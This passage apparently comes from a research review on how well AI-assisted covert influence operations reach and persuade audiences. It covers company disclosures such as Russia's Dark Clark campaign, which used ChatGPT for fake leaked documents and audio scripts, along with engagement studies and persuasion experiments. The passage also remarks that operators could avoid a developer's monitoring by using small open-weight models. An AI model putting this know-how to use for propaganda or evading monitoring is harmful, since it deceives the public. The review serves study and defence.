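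Some placements were easier to get than others, such as one persona's post in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. An outlet's Facebook follower count also does not measure how many people read any one article. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

The same operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two. Comparing them with the articles is useful because the same people produced both using AI from the same supplier, but the comparison is imperfect because long articles and short comments are different products. The difference in rating also follows partly from the choice of method, because mainstream publication defines Category Four.

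Across its 30 operations, OpenAI reports that those that get content into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts, but this broader pattern is affected by the same circularity. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the same difference among the campaigns in the October disclosure. The pattern is plausible because an established outlet brings its own readers, but proving it would take readership figures for the articles, which the Breakout Scale doesn't require.

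### Dark Clark and its internal reports

Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI rated Category Five, targeted several Latin American countries. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but also interfered in domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. It is named after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led the Social Research Center, which studied relations between India and Latin America.

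The centre employed real researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. Its staff did ordinary academic work while the operators ran deceptive campaigns elsewhere. Lautman writes that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them containing original research.

The operators of one campaign reported that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement many Poles associate with wartime massacres. They reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them. OpenAI confirmed that the stories had appeared.

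Other campaigns relied on fake recordings. In Ecuador, the operators circulated audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

A politician's reaction fits the definition of Category Five, and a government's denial usually means that some people have heard the rumour. But neither a reaction nor a denial shows how many people heard the story or believed it. Fact-checks and denials are also hard to interpret as measures of success, because they spread a story to new people while labelling it false.

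The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. However, Antoniuk reports that they also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The Peruvian story spread because teachers trusted an official-looking email and journalists covered the events. Dark Clark's rating is therefore not evidence that AI-written content can reach a Category Five audience.

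OpenAI also found that the operators took credit in their internal reports for events they had nothing to do with, so it looked for independent evidence of each success. Lautman notes that they took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Earlier reporting had linked the story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. OpenAI could not tell whether the operators were lying to their superiors or Dark Clark was part of Politology. Anthropic linked the radio operation in Bangui to Politology, so the highest-rated case from each company may have come from the same network.

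### Millions of views on a seller's dashboard

The largest audience figures in the series, millions of likes and views, come from the Malaysian platform's dashboards and are unverified and the least reliable. Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold clients access to it and advertised it as "military-grade". Its developers used Claude to build the dashboards, the software that ran the fake X accounts, and tools that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

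A seller has a reason to show clients large numbers. Even if the dashboard's figures were accurate, they would not have measured a real audience, because they counted the likes and views that the fake accounts had generated. A million views could all have come from those accounts.

Artificial views might still attract real ones if they led X to recommend a post or made a politician look popular, but Anthropic found no evidence that the operation reached authentic communities. The operation's fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, was also very new. Its domain dated from May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had published only one video.

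### Whether AI operations really fail to find audiences

The usual conclusion that exposed operations drew little engagement fits networks of fake accounts much better than it fits operations that place stories in existing media. Even for fake accounts, the low engagement might reflect how companies find and rate cases.

Early disruption is one possible explanation. Anthropic often sees an operation while the operators are still preparing it, and says that it stopped several before they could build an audience. This could well be true of Malaysia Pulse, which was less than four months old when the period covered by Anthropic's report ended. It is less convincing for the French agency, whose websites and most of whose fake accounts dated from mid-2025. The earliest bans in Anthropic's report were in December, so the network had at least four months to attract readers. Stop News had even longer,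 and its main X account still had only 172 followers ten months after OpenAI first exposed it.

Losing access to an LLM doesn't necessarily end an operation. Part of Nine-emdash Line kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered it independently. X had already suspended many of the network's accounts, which would have reduced engagement regardless of the quality of the writing. Low engagement figures in a disclosure may therefore reflect a platform's moderation as much as readers' lack of interest.

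Undetected successes are harder to rule out. The series contains only operators who used a monitored model and got caught. A skilled team with an open-weight model might never appear in it, and the series might understate the engagement of a team that edits its drafts thoroughly, because investigators can't find its posts. But a story that spreads widely attracts journalists and fact-checkers, as Dark Clark's did, so large successes are more likely to be discovered than small ones. A hidden operation with a modest but real following seems more likely than a hidden one that reached tens of millions of people.

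Public engagement doesn't measure some kinds of success. The MEK network cloned a real activist's Telegram account and used Claude to hold political conversations with the activist's contacts in Iran, who apparently did not know AI was involved. Those conversations could have influenced the contacts without drawing any likes. The Emirati campaign wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes this testimony in its overview as delivered in a live session, but says in the case itself that it could not confirm that any of the testimony reached the intended audience. The campaign's Category Three rating reflects what Anthropic could confirm, and the campaign may have achieved more.

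Companies also rate operations that used their own products, which gives them reasons to rate the operations either too low or too high. A low rating makes the product look less harmful, while a dramatic case makes the investigators look effective. Anthropic sometimes claims more than it can know. It concluded that the Kenyan tweets failed to reach any real people, even though local influencers with followers of their own had helped to spread them. Anthropic could properly report only that it had found no sign of wider spread.

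OpenAI's ratings have had somewhat more outside scrutiny. The research on Stop News lowered the estimate of its reach, and the fact-checks and official denials in Latin America supported the high rating for Dark Clark. OpenAI also had little to gain from announcing that a Category Five operation had used ChatGPT, which makes that rating more credible. The ratings for persona accounts are harder for outsiders to check because the platforms hold the full view counts and many of the accounts no longer exist.

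## Engagement with AI-written posts across whole platforms

Some researchers sample a large number of ordinary posts, rather than posts from exposed operations, identify the AI-generated ones, and compare their engagement with that of the rest. Most of the AI posts in these samples probably come from ordinary users, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to AI content in general than of how influence operations perform.

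Most of these studies identify AI writing with a detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Detectors make mistakes, which can bias the comparison. In early 2023, researchers could also rely on bots accidentally revealing themselves.

### The fox8 botnet

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. Some of these could have come from people quoting ChatGPT or joking about it, so the phrase alone did not prove that an account was a bot. But some of the accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news, whose name closely resembled that of a real news outlet. They then collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites and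 concluded that the accounts belonged to a single network that probably used ChatGPT.

The operators had unknowingly posted the model's refusal messages and used every account to promote the same few sites. A search for refusals would miss operators who read drafts before posting them. Engagement figures for accounts found this way would therefore describe careless operators, who may also be worse at attracting an audience.

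### How much of what people see is AI-written

The best recent figures on what people see come from Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, analysed 1,002,627 posts (a count reported by PPC Land) from the feeds of people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their results. The table shows the share of posts that the detector classified as fully AI-written between April and June 2026, as reported by The Decoder.

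| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

AI-written text reaches people on these platforms, but the figures don't measure whether anyone read or liked it. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that Spero, Pangram's chief executive, expects the true proportions of AI-written posts to be higher, because people who install a detector probably avoid accounts that post AI content.

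Estimates for LinkedIn vary widely. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that GPTZero, another detection company, flagged 42 per cent of the LinkedIn posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 18 per cent of 43 million posts across social media. The *LinkedIn AI Content Study* by a third company, Originality.ai, classified 81 per cent of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as likely AI. All three companies sell detectors and benefit from high figures. Their samples also differ. Originality.ai collected public posts on nine topics, while Pangram counted posts its users came across. If many AI posts get few views, a sample of everything published will contain a higher share of AI posts than a sample of what people see.

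Pangram left out posts of fewer than 50 words, the kind that persona accounts on X often publish. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) included short posts in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*. They ran detectors on 24.7 million tweets about the US presidential election from July to September 2024 and classified 1.4 per cent of the texts and 12 per cent of the images as AI-generated. The share of AI text has probably risen since then.

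### Engagement with AI-written text

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected about 2.4 million posts from 2022 to 2024: articles on the blogging platform Medium, answers on Quora and comments on Reddit. They trained a detector on text from 12 LLMs and on human posts from before 2022. It wrongly flagged 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of human posts, depending on the platform. By October 2024, it classified 37 per cent of new Medium articles as AI-written. On Quora the share peaked at 39 per cent in August 2023 and then fell to about 20 per cent. On Reddit it stayed below 3 per cent.

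The researchers compared engagement only on Medium, using 16,600 articles, half of them classified as AI-written. The AI articles averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, compared with 128 likes and 7.4 comments for the human ones. Part of this gap arose because authors with fewer followers used AI more. But AI articles also did worse among authors with similar followings.

| Author's followers | Average likes, AI | Average likes, human | Difference |
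|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 49 | 79 | 38% fewer |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 112 | 192 | 42% fewer |
| More than 5,000 | 127 | 212 | 40% fewer |

Sun and colleagues do not report matching the articles by topic or date. If the sample covers the whole period, many of the human articles are from before ChatGPT's release and had longer to collect likes. AI-written text was also most common in articles about technology and software, which may draw fewer likes no matter who writes them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much readers prefer human writing.

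In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found a different result on Reddit. They studied 51 large subreddits (topic-based communities) from 2022 to 2024, keeping only comments of at least 250 tokens, about nine million. A comment counted as AI-written only if their detector gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. They measured engagement as upvotes minus downvotes and compared AI comments with human ones from the same subreddit and month.

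La Cava and colleagues found no consistent difference between the scores of AI and human comments in 76 of 102 comparisons. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the others and lower in one, in the r/worldnews subreddit in June 2023. Ten of those 25 came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect was about 0.28 on Cliff's delta. This measure is the share of AI–human pairs in which the AI comment scores higher minus the share in which the human comment does. If there are no ties, 0.28 means that the AI comment scores higher in 64 per cent of pairs. The average is probably an overestimate, because it includes only the resamples that gave a significant result.

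Another seven significant comparisons came from r/teenagers between April 2022 and May 2023, starting months before ChatGPT was released. La Cava and colleagues attribute the early examples to older text generators, but they also describe these examples as repetitive and unpunctuated, which could equally describe spam written by teenagers. Two others came from r/politics during the 2024 US election campaign. These two are the most relevant to influence operations, but the study did not examine who wrote the comments or why.

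Matching by subreddit and month removes only some of the problems in the Medium comparison. AI comments were longer than human ones in every type of community, and La Cava and colleagues did not control for length, topic or the author's popularity. Followers also matter less on Reddit, where people mostly come across comments by opening a discussion. An obscure account's comment may therefore have a better chance of being read there than its article would on Medium.

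Neither study measured views, so if an AI article on Medium has fewer likes, it is unclear whether readers disliked it or fewer people saw it.

### Replies by an openly artificial account

Grok, the chatbot built into X, replies publicly when users tag it, so its posts can be identified as AI-written without a detector. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts. They left out the post that started each conversation, which usually gets far more engagement than the replies, and compared Grok's replies with those of people in the same conversation.

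Grok's replies got 8.3 per cent fewer likes and 37.5 per cent fewer replies than people's did. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that Grok discourages discussion, and suggest that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. But much of the gap in replies may arise because Grok automatically replies to people who tag it, which adds to their reply counts, while its own answers get no automatic reply. A satisfactory answer also often ends the exchange. Migliarini and colleagues do not mention removing Grok's replies from the human totals, so the gap in likes is the better guide to what people thought of its posts.

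That gap is small given that Grok's account makes no attempt to seem human. A persona account would hide its use of AI and could write with the anger or group loyalty that Grok's posts lack, so the result doesn't show how well such an account would do.

Evidence from LinkedIn is thinner. Originality.ai studied 3,368 long posts from 99 influential profiles in 2025 and classified 54 per cent as likely AI. Human posts got more engagement in industries where trust and credibility matter most, according to PPC Land. These profiles already had large audiences, unlike most fake accounts. LinkedIn also tries to suppress automated content, so low engagement with AI posts there may partly reflect the platform's own decisions. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day and has introduced a button for reporting "AI slop".

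### Pictures and video that attracted Community Notes

The strongest evidence that AI content gets more engagement is about pictures and video, and comes from Community Notes, a system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 posts that had received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used an LLM to find the posts that a note described as AI-generated, and it identified 6,024, or 7.3 per cent. On average, these got 40 per cent more views, 48 per cent more likes and 17 per cent more reposts than the other misleading posts.

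The researchers then controlled for each post's month, topic, tone, type of media, believability and harmfulness, and for the account's age, verification status, number of followers and number of accounts it followed. The advantage shrank to 12 per cent more views, 19 per cent more likes and 16 per cent more reposts. That suggests only about 6 per cent more likes and 3 per cent more reposts per view. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate models, but it suggests that AI posts did better largely because X showed them to more people.

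The study contains very little AI-written text. Only 12.6 per cent of the AI posts, or about 760, had no picture or video attached, and the paper's example of such a post links to media elsewhere. Notes also rarely help to identify AI writing, because a note on a false claim usually explains why the claim is false, whether or not an LLM wrote the post. Some AI-written text is therefore probably in the comparison group. The results describe AI pictures and video much better than AI-written text.

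In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) extended this work to January 2026 with about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts, all involving images or video. They identified AI content from keywords in the notes and from a model that examined the post, the note and the media. They called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1 per cent for its month and media type.

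Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among posts overall, and AI videos 1.25 times. About 1.6 per cent of AI images went viral, compared with 0.9 per cent of real images with misleading captions. The AI posts attracted likes more than replies or reposts, while real images with misleading captions prompted more discussion. The researchers did not control for account size in this comparison.

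### Why the results for pictures disagree

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite without relying on notes. It examined 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit, collected during the last days of the campaign and the day after the vote. A detector checked every image and classified 5.9 per cent as AI-generated.

On X, AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the posts but received only 0.5 per cent of the views, so the average AI image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average real one. Likes and reposts followed a similar pattern, and AI images did worse among left-leaning, right-leaning and unclassified accounts. Fabrications that could pass for news photographs did better than most other political AI images, but they were rare.

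Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study found its posts. People can only write notes on posts they have seen, so the Community Notes samples leave out most AI pictures that nobody noticed. The posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data averaged about two million views, while typical tweets from the Iranian operation STORM-2035 had a few hundred. The Canadian study included pictures that hardly anyone noticed. Both results could be right if most AI images get little attention but a few spread very widely.

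Sampling only posts with notes may also exaggerate the success of AI posts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI images received their first note after a median of 11.7 hours, compared with 9.4 hours for miscaptioned images. If users correct harmless-looking AI images only after the images become popular, the AI posts in the sample will be more popular than AI posts in general.

Account size matters too. Most of the heaviest sharers of AI images in Canada had modest followings, and Livernoche and colleagues did not adjust for this when they compared views. Drolsbach and colleagues did, and they describe AI misinformation as coming from smaller accounts. Those accounts still averaged 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the others, and few persona accounts have nearly that many.

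| Material | How researchers identified AI | What they held constant | Result for AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium articles | Text detector | Range of followers | About 40% fewer likes |
| Long Reddit comments | Strict text detector | Subreddit and month | Usually no consistent difference, sometimes higher scores |
| Grok's replies on X | Known account | Conversation | 8% fewer likes, 38% fewer replies |
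| Misleading posts on X, mostly with pictures or video | Community Notes | Account, content and month | 19% more likes, 16% more reposts |
| Canadian election images on X | Image detector | Political leaning | Far fewer views |

### The effect of a label

People seem to engage less with a post when they know that AI made it. Copenhagen Business School researchers showed people identical content with and without an AI label, and the label reduced engagement. The drop was largest for emotional posts, according to Sørensen. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* summarises research that combined eight experiments with an analysis of a million TikTok posts and found 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes when people knew AI was involved.

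*Social network, i post creati con l'IA perdono fino al 24%* (Pace, 2026) reports a larger gap, found by the influencer-marketing company Kolsquare in a study of 87,000 Instagram and TikTok posts. In Italy, AI posts got 17 to 24 per cent fewer interactions than other posts by the same authors. Comparing posts by the same author removes differences in audience size, but authors may use AI for the posts they care about least. Kolsquare also has a commercial interest in the finding because it earns money by connecting brands with human influencers.

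Not every study finds a penalty. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. The study compared AI posts only with each other, and creators chose which posts to label, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment with identical content. About half of the AI content in the study was unlabelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines labelling under EU law, points out that lower engagement could discourage people from disclosing AI use.

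These penalties would hardly affect a covert campaign that relies on text. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that X and LinkedIn do not require users to disclose AI content, and that platforms with disclosure rules usually apply them to realistic pictures, audio or video. A comment from an invented voter would normally carry no label, so it would lose engagement only if readers guessed that an AI wrote it. Williams and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers often fail to recognize AI-written text.

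### Ordinary users, commercial pages and campaigns

Much of the AI text on LinkedIn comes from people posting under their own names to promote their careers or businesses. Their colleagues may like a post out of politeness or because they know the author, but a fake account has no colleagues to do this.

Livernoche and colleagues cite research by Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein on Facebook pages that mass-produce eye-catching AI images to gain followers and make money. The success of these commercial pages is a poor guide to how propaganda would do, because they can post whatever attracts the most attention, while a political operation has to include its message. Commercial and political operations can overlap, though, as they do in Taiwan's content farms.

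Even the Community Notes studies are not about influence operations, since a misleading post can be a joke, a hoax or an honest mistake. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, 19 per cent of AI posts were about entertainment, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and an LLM rated 77 per cent of the AI posts as hard to believe. Many people may have liked a picture because it was funny or striking, without being fooled by it.

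Chen and colleagues' findings are more relevant to organised activity. About 3 per cent of the accounts that shared AI-written tweets accounted for 80 per cent of those tweets. The accounts whose AI posts were shared most were more likely to lean right, pay for X's premium service and behave like bots. Bot-like behaviour does not prove a covert campaign, and the study did not compare engagement with AI and human tweets.

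AI comments can also increase engagement with somebody else's post. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* describes a study by Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Mikhail Lysyakov of a bot that commented on users' public posts. Posts with a bot comment got 23 per cent more comments and 11 per cent more likes. Fake commenters could in principle do the same for an operation's posts, even if nobody likes their comments. But the posts in this study came from real users whose peers were already there to respond. The French agency's fake commenters lacked that advantage.

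## Randomised experiments on AI-written messages

AI articles on Medium got fewer likes than human ones partly because their authors had fewer followers. A randomised experiment removes such differences by assigning people at random to read AI or human text. If enough people take part, the two groups will have similar ages, politics and habits, so the text is the cause if their responses differ by more than chance would explain.

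Randomised experiments can establish cause and effect only for the comparisons they randomise. An experiment that compares AI text with no text can show that the AI text had an effect, but not that it worked better than human text would have. To show that, researchers also have to assign some participants human text on the same subject. Most experiments that include such a group measure persuasion, and very few measure engagement.

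### Real propaganda and GPT-3's versions

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and, as a control, gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything about them.

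| What participants read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| Only GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from instructions edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The best of the three articles per topic from edited instructions | 52.7% |

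The unedited GPT-3 articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals. When people chose among the articles or edited the instructions, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison in the last row, where GPT-3 beats the original propaganda with 52.7 per cent, is biased in GPT-3's favour. The researchers used participants' answers to pick the highest-scoring of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, and each score was partly luck. The original propaganda had only one version per topic. A real operator would have to guess which draft was best or test the drafts on an audience first.

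The experiment also gives a rare measurement related to the usable output rate, the unknown in Musser's cost model. Of GPT-3's 18 unedited articles, 16 (89 per cent) made the intended claim, far above the 25 per cent at which Musser's operators break even on average. But Musser modelled short posts, the researchers had already discarded articles that were too long or too short, and an operator might reject a draft even if it made the intended claim.

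Participants gave their opinions straight after reading, on subjects such as Syrian oil that few Americans have firm views about. That probably explains why the effects, about 19 points for GPT-3's articles and 23 for the originals, were much larger than in experiments on familiar policies. Participants also rated GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals, although only 38.7 per cent found the originals trustworthy. Such ratings are a weaker test of persuasion than agreement is because, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out, people can think better of a message without changing their minds.

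Other comparisons from the GPT-3 period also found small differences. Wack and colleagues' survey of American adults found no significant difference between DCWeekly's copied and AI-assisted articles. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3.

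### Model size and single messages

GPT-3 is long out of date, so it matters whether newer and larger models write more persuasive messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words about ten US policy issues. In April and May 2024, they randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read an AI message, a message by human researchers, or no message.

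A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for. Persuasiveness rose by about 0.9 points with each doubling of model size, or about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of size).

The slope overstates how much size helped, because the smallest models often wrote incoherently or strayed from the topic. Once the researchers accounted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a Chinese open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

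Persuasive effects varied more between individual messages (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than between models (1.0 point). An operator who wants persuasive posts therefore has little reason to pay for a leading model or accept its developer's monitoring, and more reason to find out which drafts persuade people.

### Conversations with a chatbot

An LLM can also reply to the reader, which makes it more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking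 to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers tested what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear about AI propaganda, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.59 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion also raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o version.

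Most of the persuasive effect came from facts, or from claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because another model instructed to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

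That finding may not apply to propaganda. The models in this experiment argued for policies and could use any supporting evidence, whereas an influence operation often needs people to believe one particular false story. The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it measured how persuasive AI conversations are but can't show whether people would have been less persuasive.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

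The same group then compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British participants typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could earn up to £1,000 for coming first.

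| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The effects are measured against a chat about a neutral topic. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first four rows did better than the AI by more than chance would explain.

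The AI's lead came from its speed and length. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

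This result matters for persona accounts because they have to pass as human. An invented voter who instantly replies with 300 words of statistics will look like a bot, and participants in the experiment rated the slower AI as more human. To avoid suspicion, an operator would have to give up most of what put the AI ahead of the experts.

The AI would still have an advantage over ordinary staff. At human speed it matched coached debate champions, who moved opinion about 5 points more than random members of the public did. Influence operations' staff probably fall between these two groups, since they are rarely champions but get a lot of practice. An LLM may therefore save a covert operation money by providing close to expert debating very cheaply, even where it is no more persuasive than the best people.

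When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had worn off. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even so, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by participants' wish to please the researchers, a common worry about surveys that ask for opinions straight after a message.

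Participants also judged accuracy poorly. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, so readers are unlikely to protect themselves by noticing an operation's mistakes.

### From opinions to actions

A text that changes people's opinions does not necessarily make them more likely to act, whether by liking, replying or clicking. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting people sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

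The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, or practically none. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the approaches raised it by 23.7.

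Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who did. Influence operations often reach people who already agree with them, as the Russian posts on Twitter did in 2016, so an opinion survey could miss an effect on their behaviour. However, Eady and colleagues found no sign that the Russian posts affected voting either.

Unlike the two petition experiments, the study of expert persuaders compared AI with human persuaders in one test of behaviour. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

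AI labels reduced engagement in several of the studies described earlier, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is another sign that engagement and persuasion can change independently. Persuasion experiments are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many likes an AI-written post will get, which requires experiments that count reactions.

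### AI tools on a simulated platform

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a Reddit-like discussion site and recruited 680 Americans to use it in groups of five. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each group to have either no AI or one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

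People with AI tools wrote longer comments. Those with the chat assistant averaged 29 words, compared with 19 in the groups without AI. All four tools increased "dislike" reactions, and only suggested replies also increased "love" reactions. Participants rated the replies they received lower in every AI condition except suggested replies.

Groups that used conversation starters shared the talking more evenly, and comments written with that tool were more likely to get a reply. The tool may not have caused the extra replies, however. Groups were randomly assigned to have it, but participants chose when to use it and may have done so for comments that would have drawn replies anyway.

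Of these results, the dislikes come closest to showing a penalty for AI writing, but there are other explanations. Other members suspected between 38 and 44 per cent of participants in the AI groups of using AI, compared with 14 per cent in the groups without it. People who have an AI tool will suspect that others have one too, and may react to that suspicion rather than to the writing. Readers of a persona account would have less reason to be suspicious.

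The experiment also does not compare AI text with human text. Only 13 to 16 per cent of the final comments in the chat condition directly reused the assistant's wording, because participants mostly used it to check facts or find ideas. Members of a group react to one another, so the effective sample is closer to 136 separate discussions, or about 27 per condition, than to 680 independent people. Møller and colleagues provide good evidence that AI help can produce more text without making it more welcome, but much weaker evidence about fully automated posts.

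### Advertisements shown to a real audience

The largest test with real clicks comes from advertising. In October 2024, Ju and Aral had 2,234 Americans write adverts for a think tank's annual report (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025). They randomly assigned each participant to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Those who worked with the AI produced 50 per cent more adverts each.

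Ju and Aral then paid to show about 2,000 of the adverts on X for 20 days in early 2025. The adverts got 4,932,373 views and 7,546 clicks, or about one click for every 650 views. Adverts from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in clicks per view, cost per click or time spent reading the report. For clicks per view, the estimate implies a 95 per cent interval from about 6 per cent fewer with AI to 4 per cent more, which rules out a big advantage for either kind of team on that measure.

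A separate group of people had rated the adverts beforehand, preferring the text from the human-AI teams but the images from the human-human teams. Adverts with better text tended to get more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the AI teams' better writing raised clicks per view by about 1 per cent, or some 75 clicks over the whole campaign. The experiment did not randomise text quality, so other differences between the adverts could explain part of even this small gain.

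A click cost $7.53 on average, about as much as writing 21 short posts by hand at the midpoints of Musser's ranges. An operation that buys its audience this way would therefore reduce its total costs only slightly even if its text were free.

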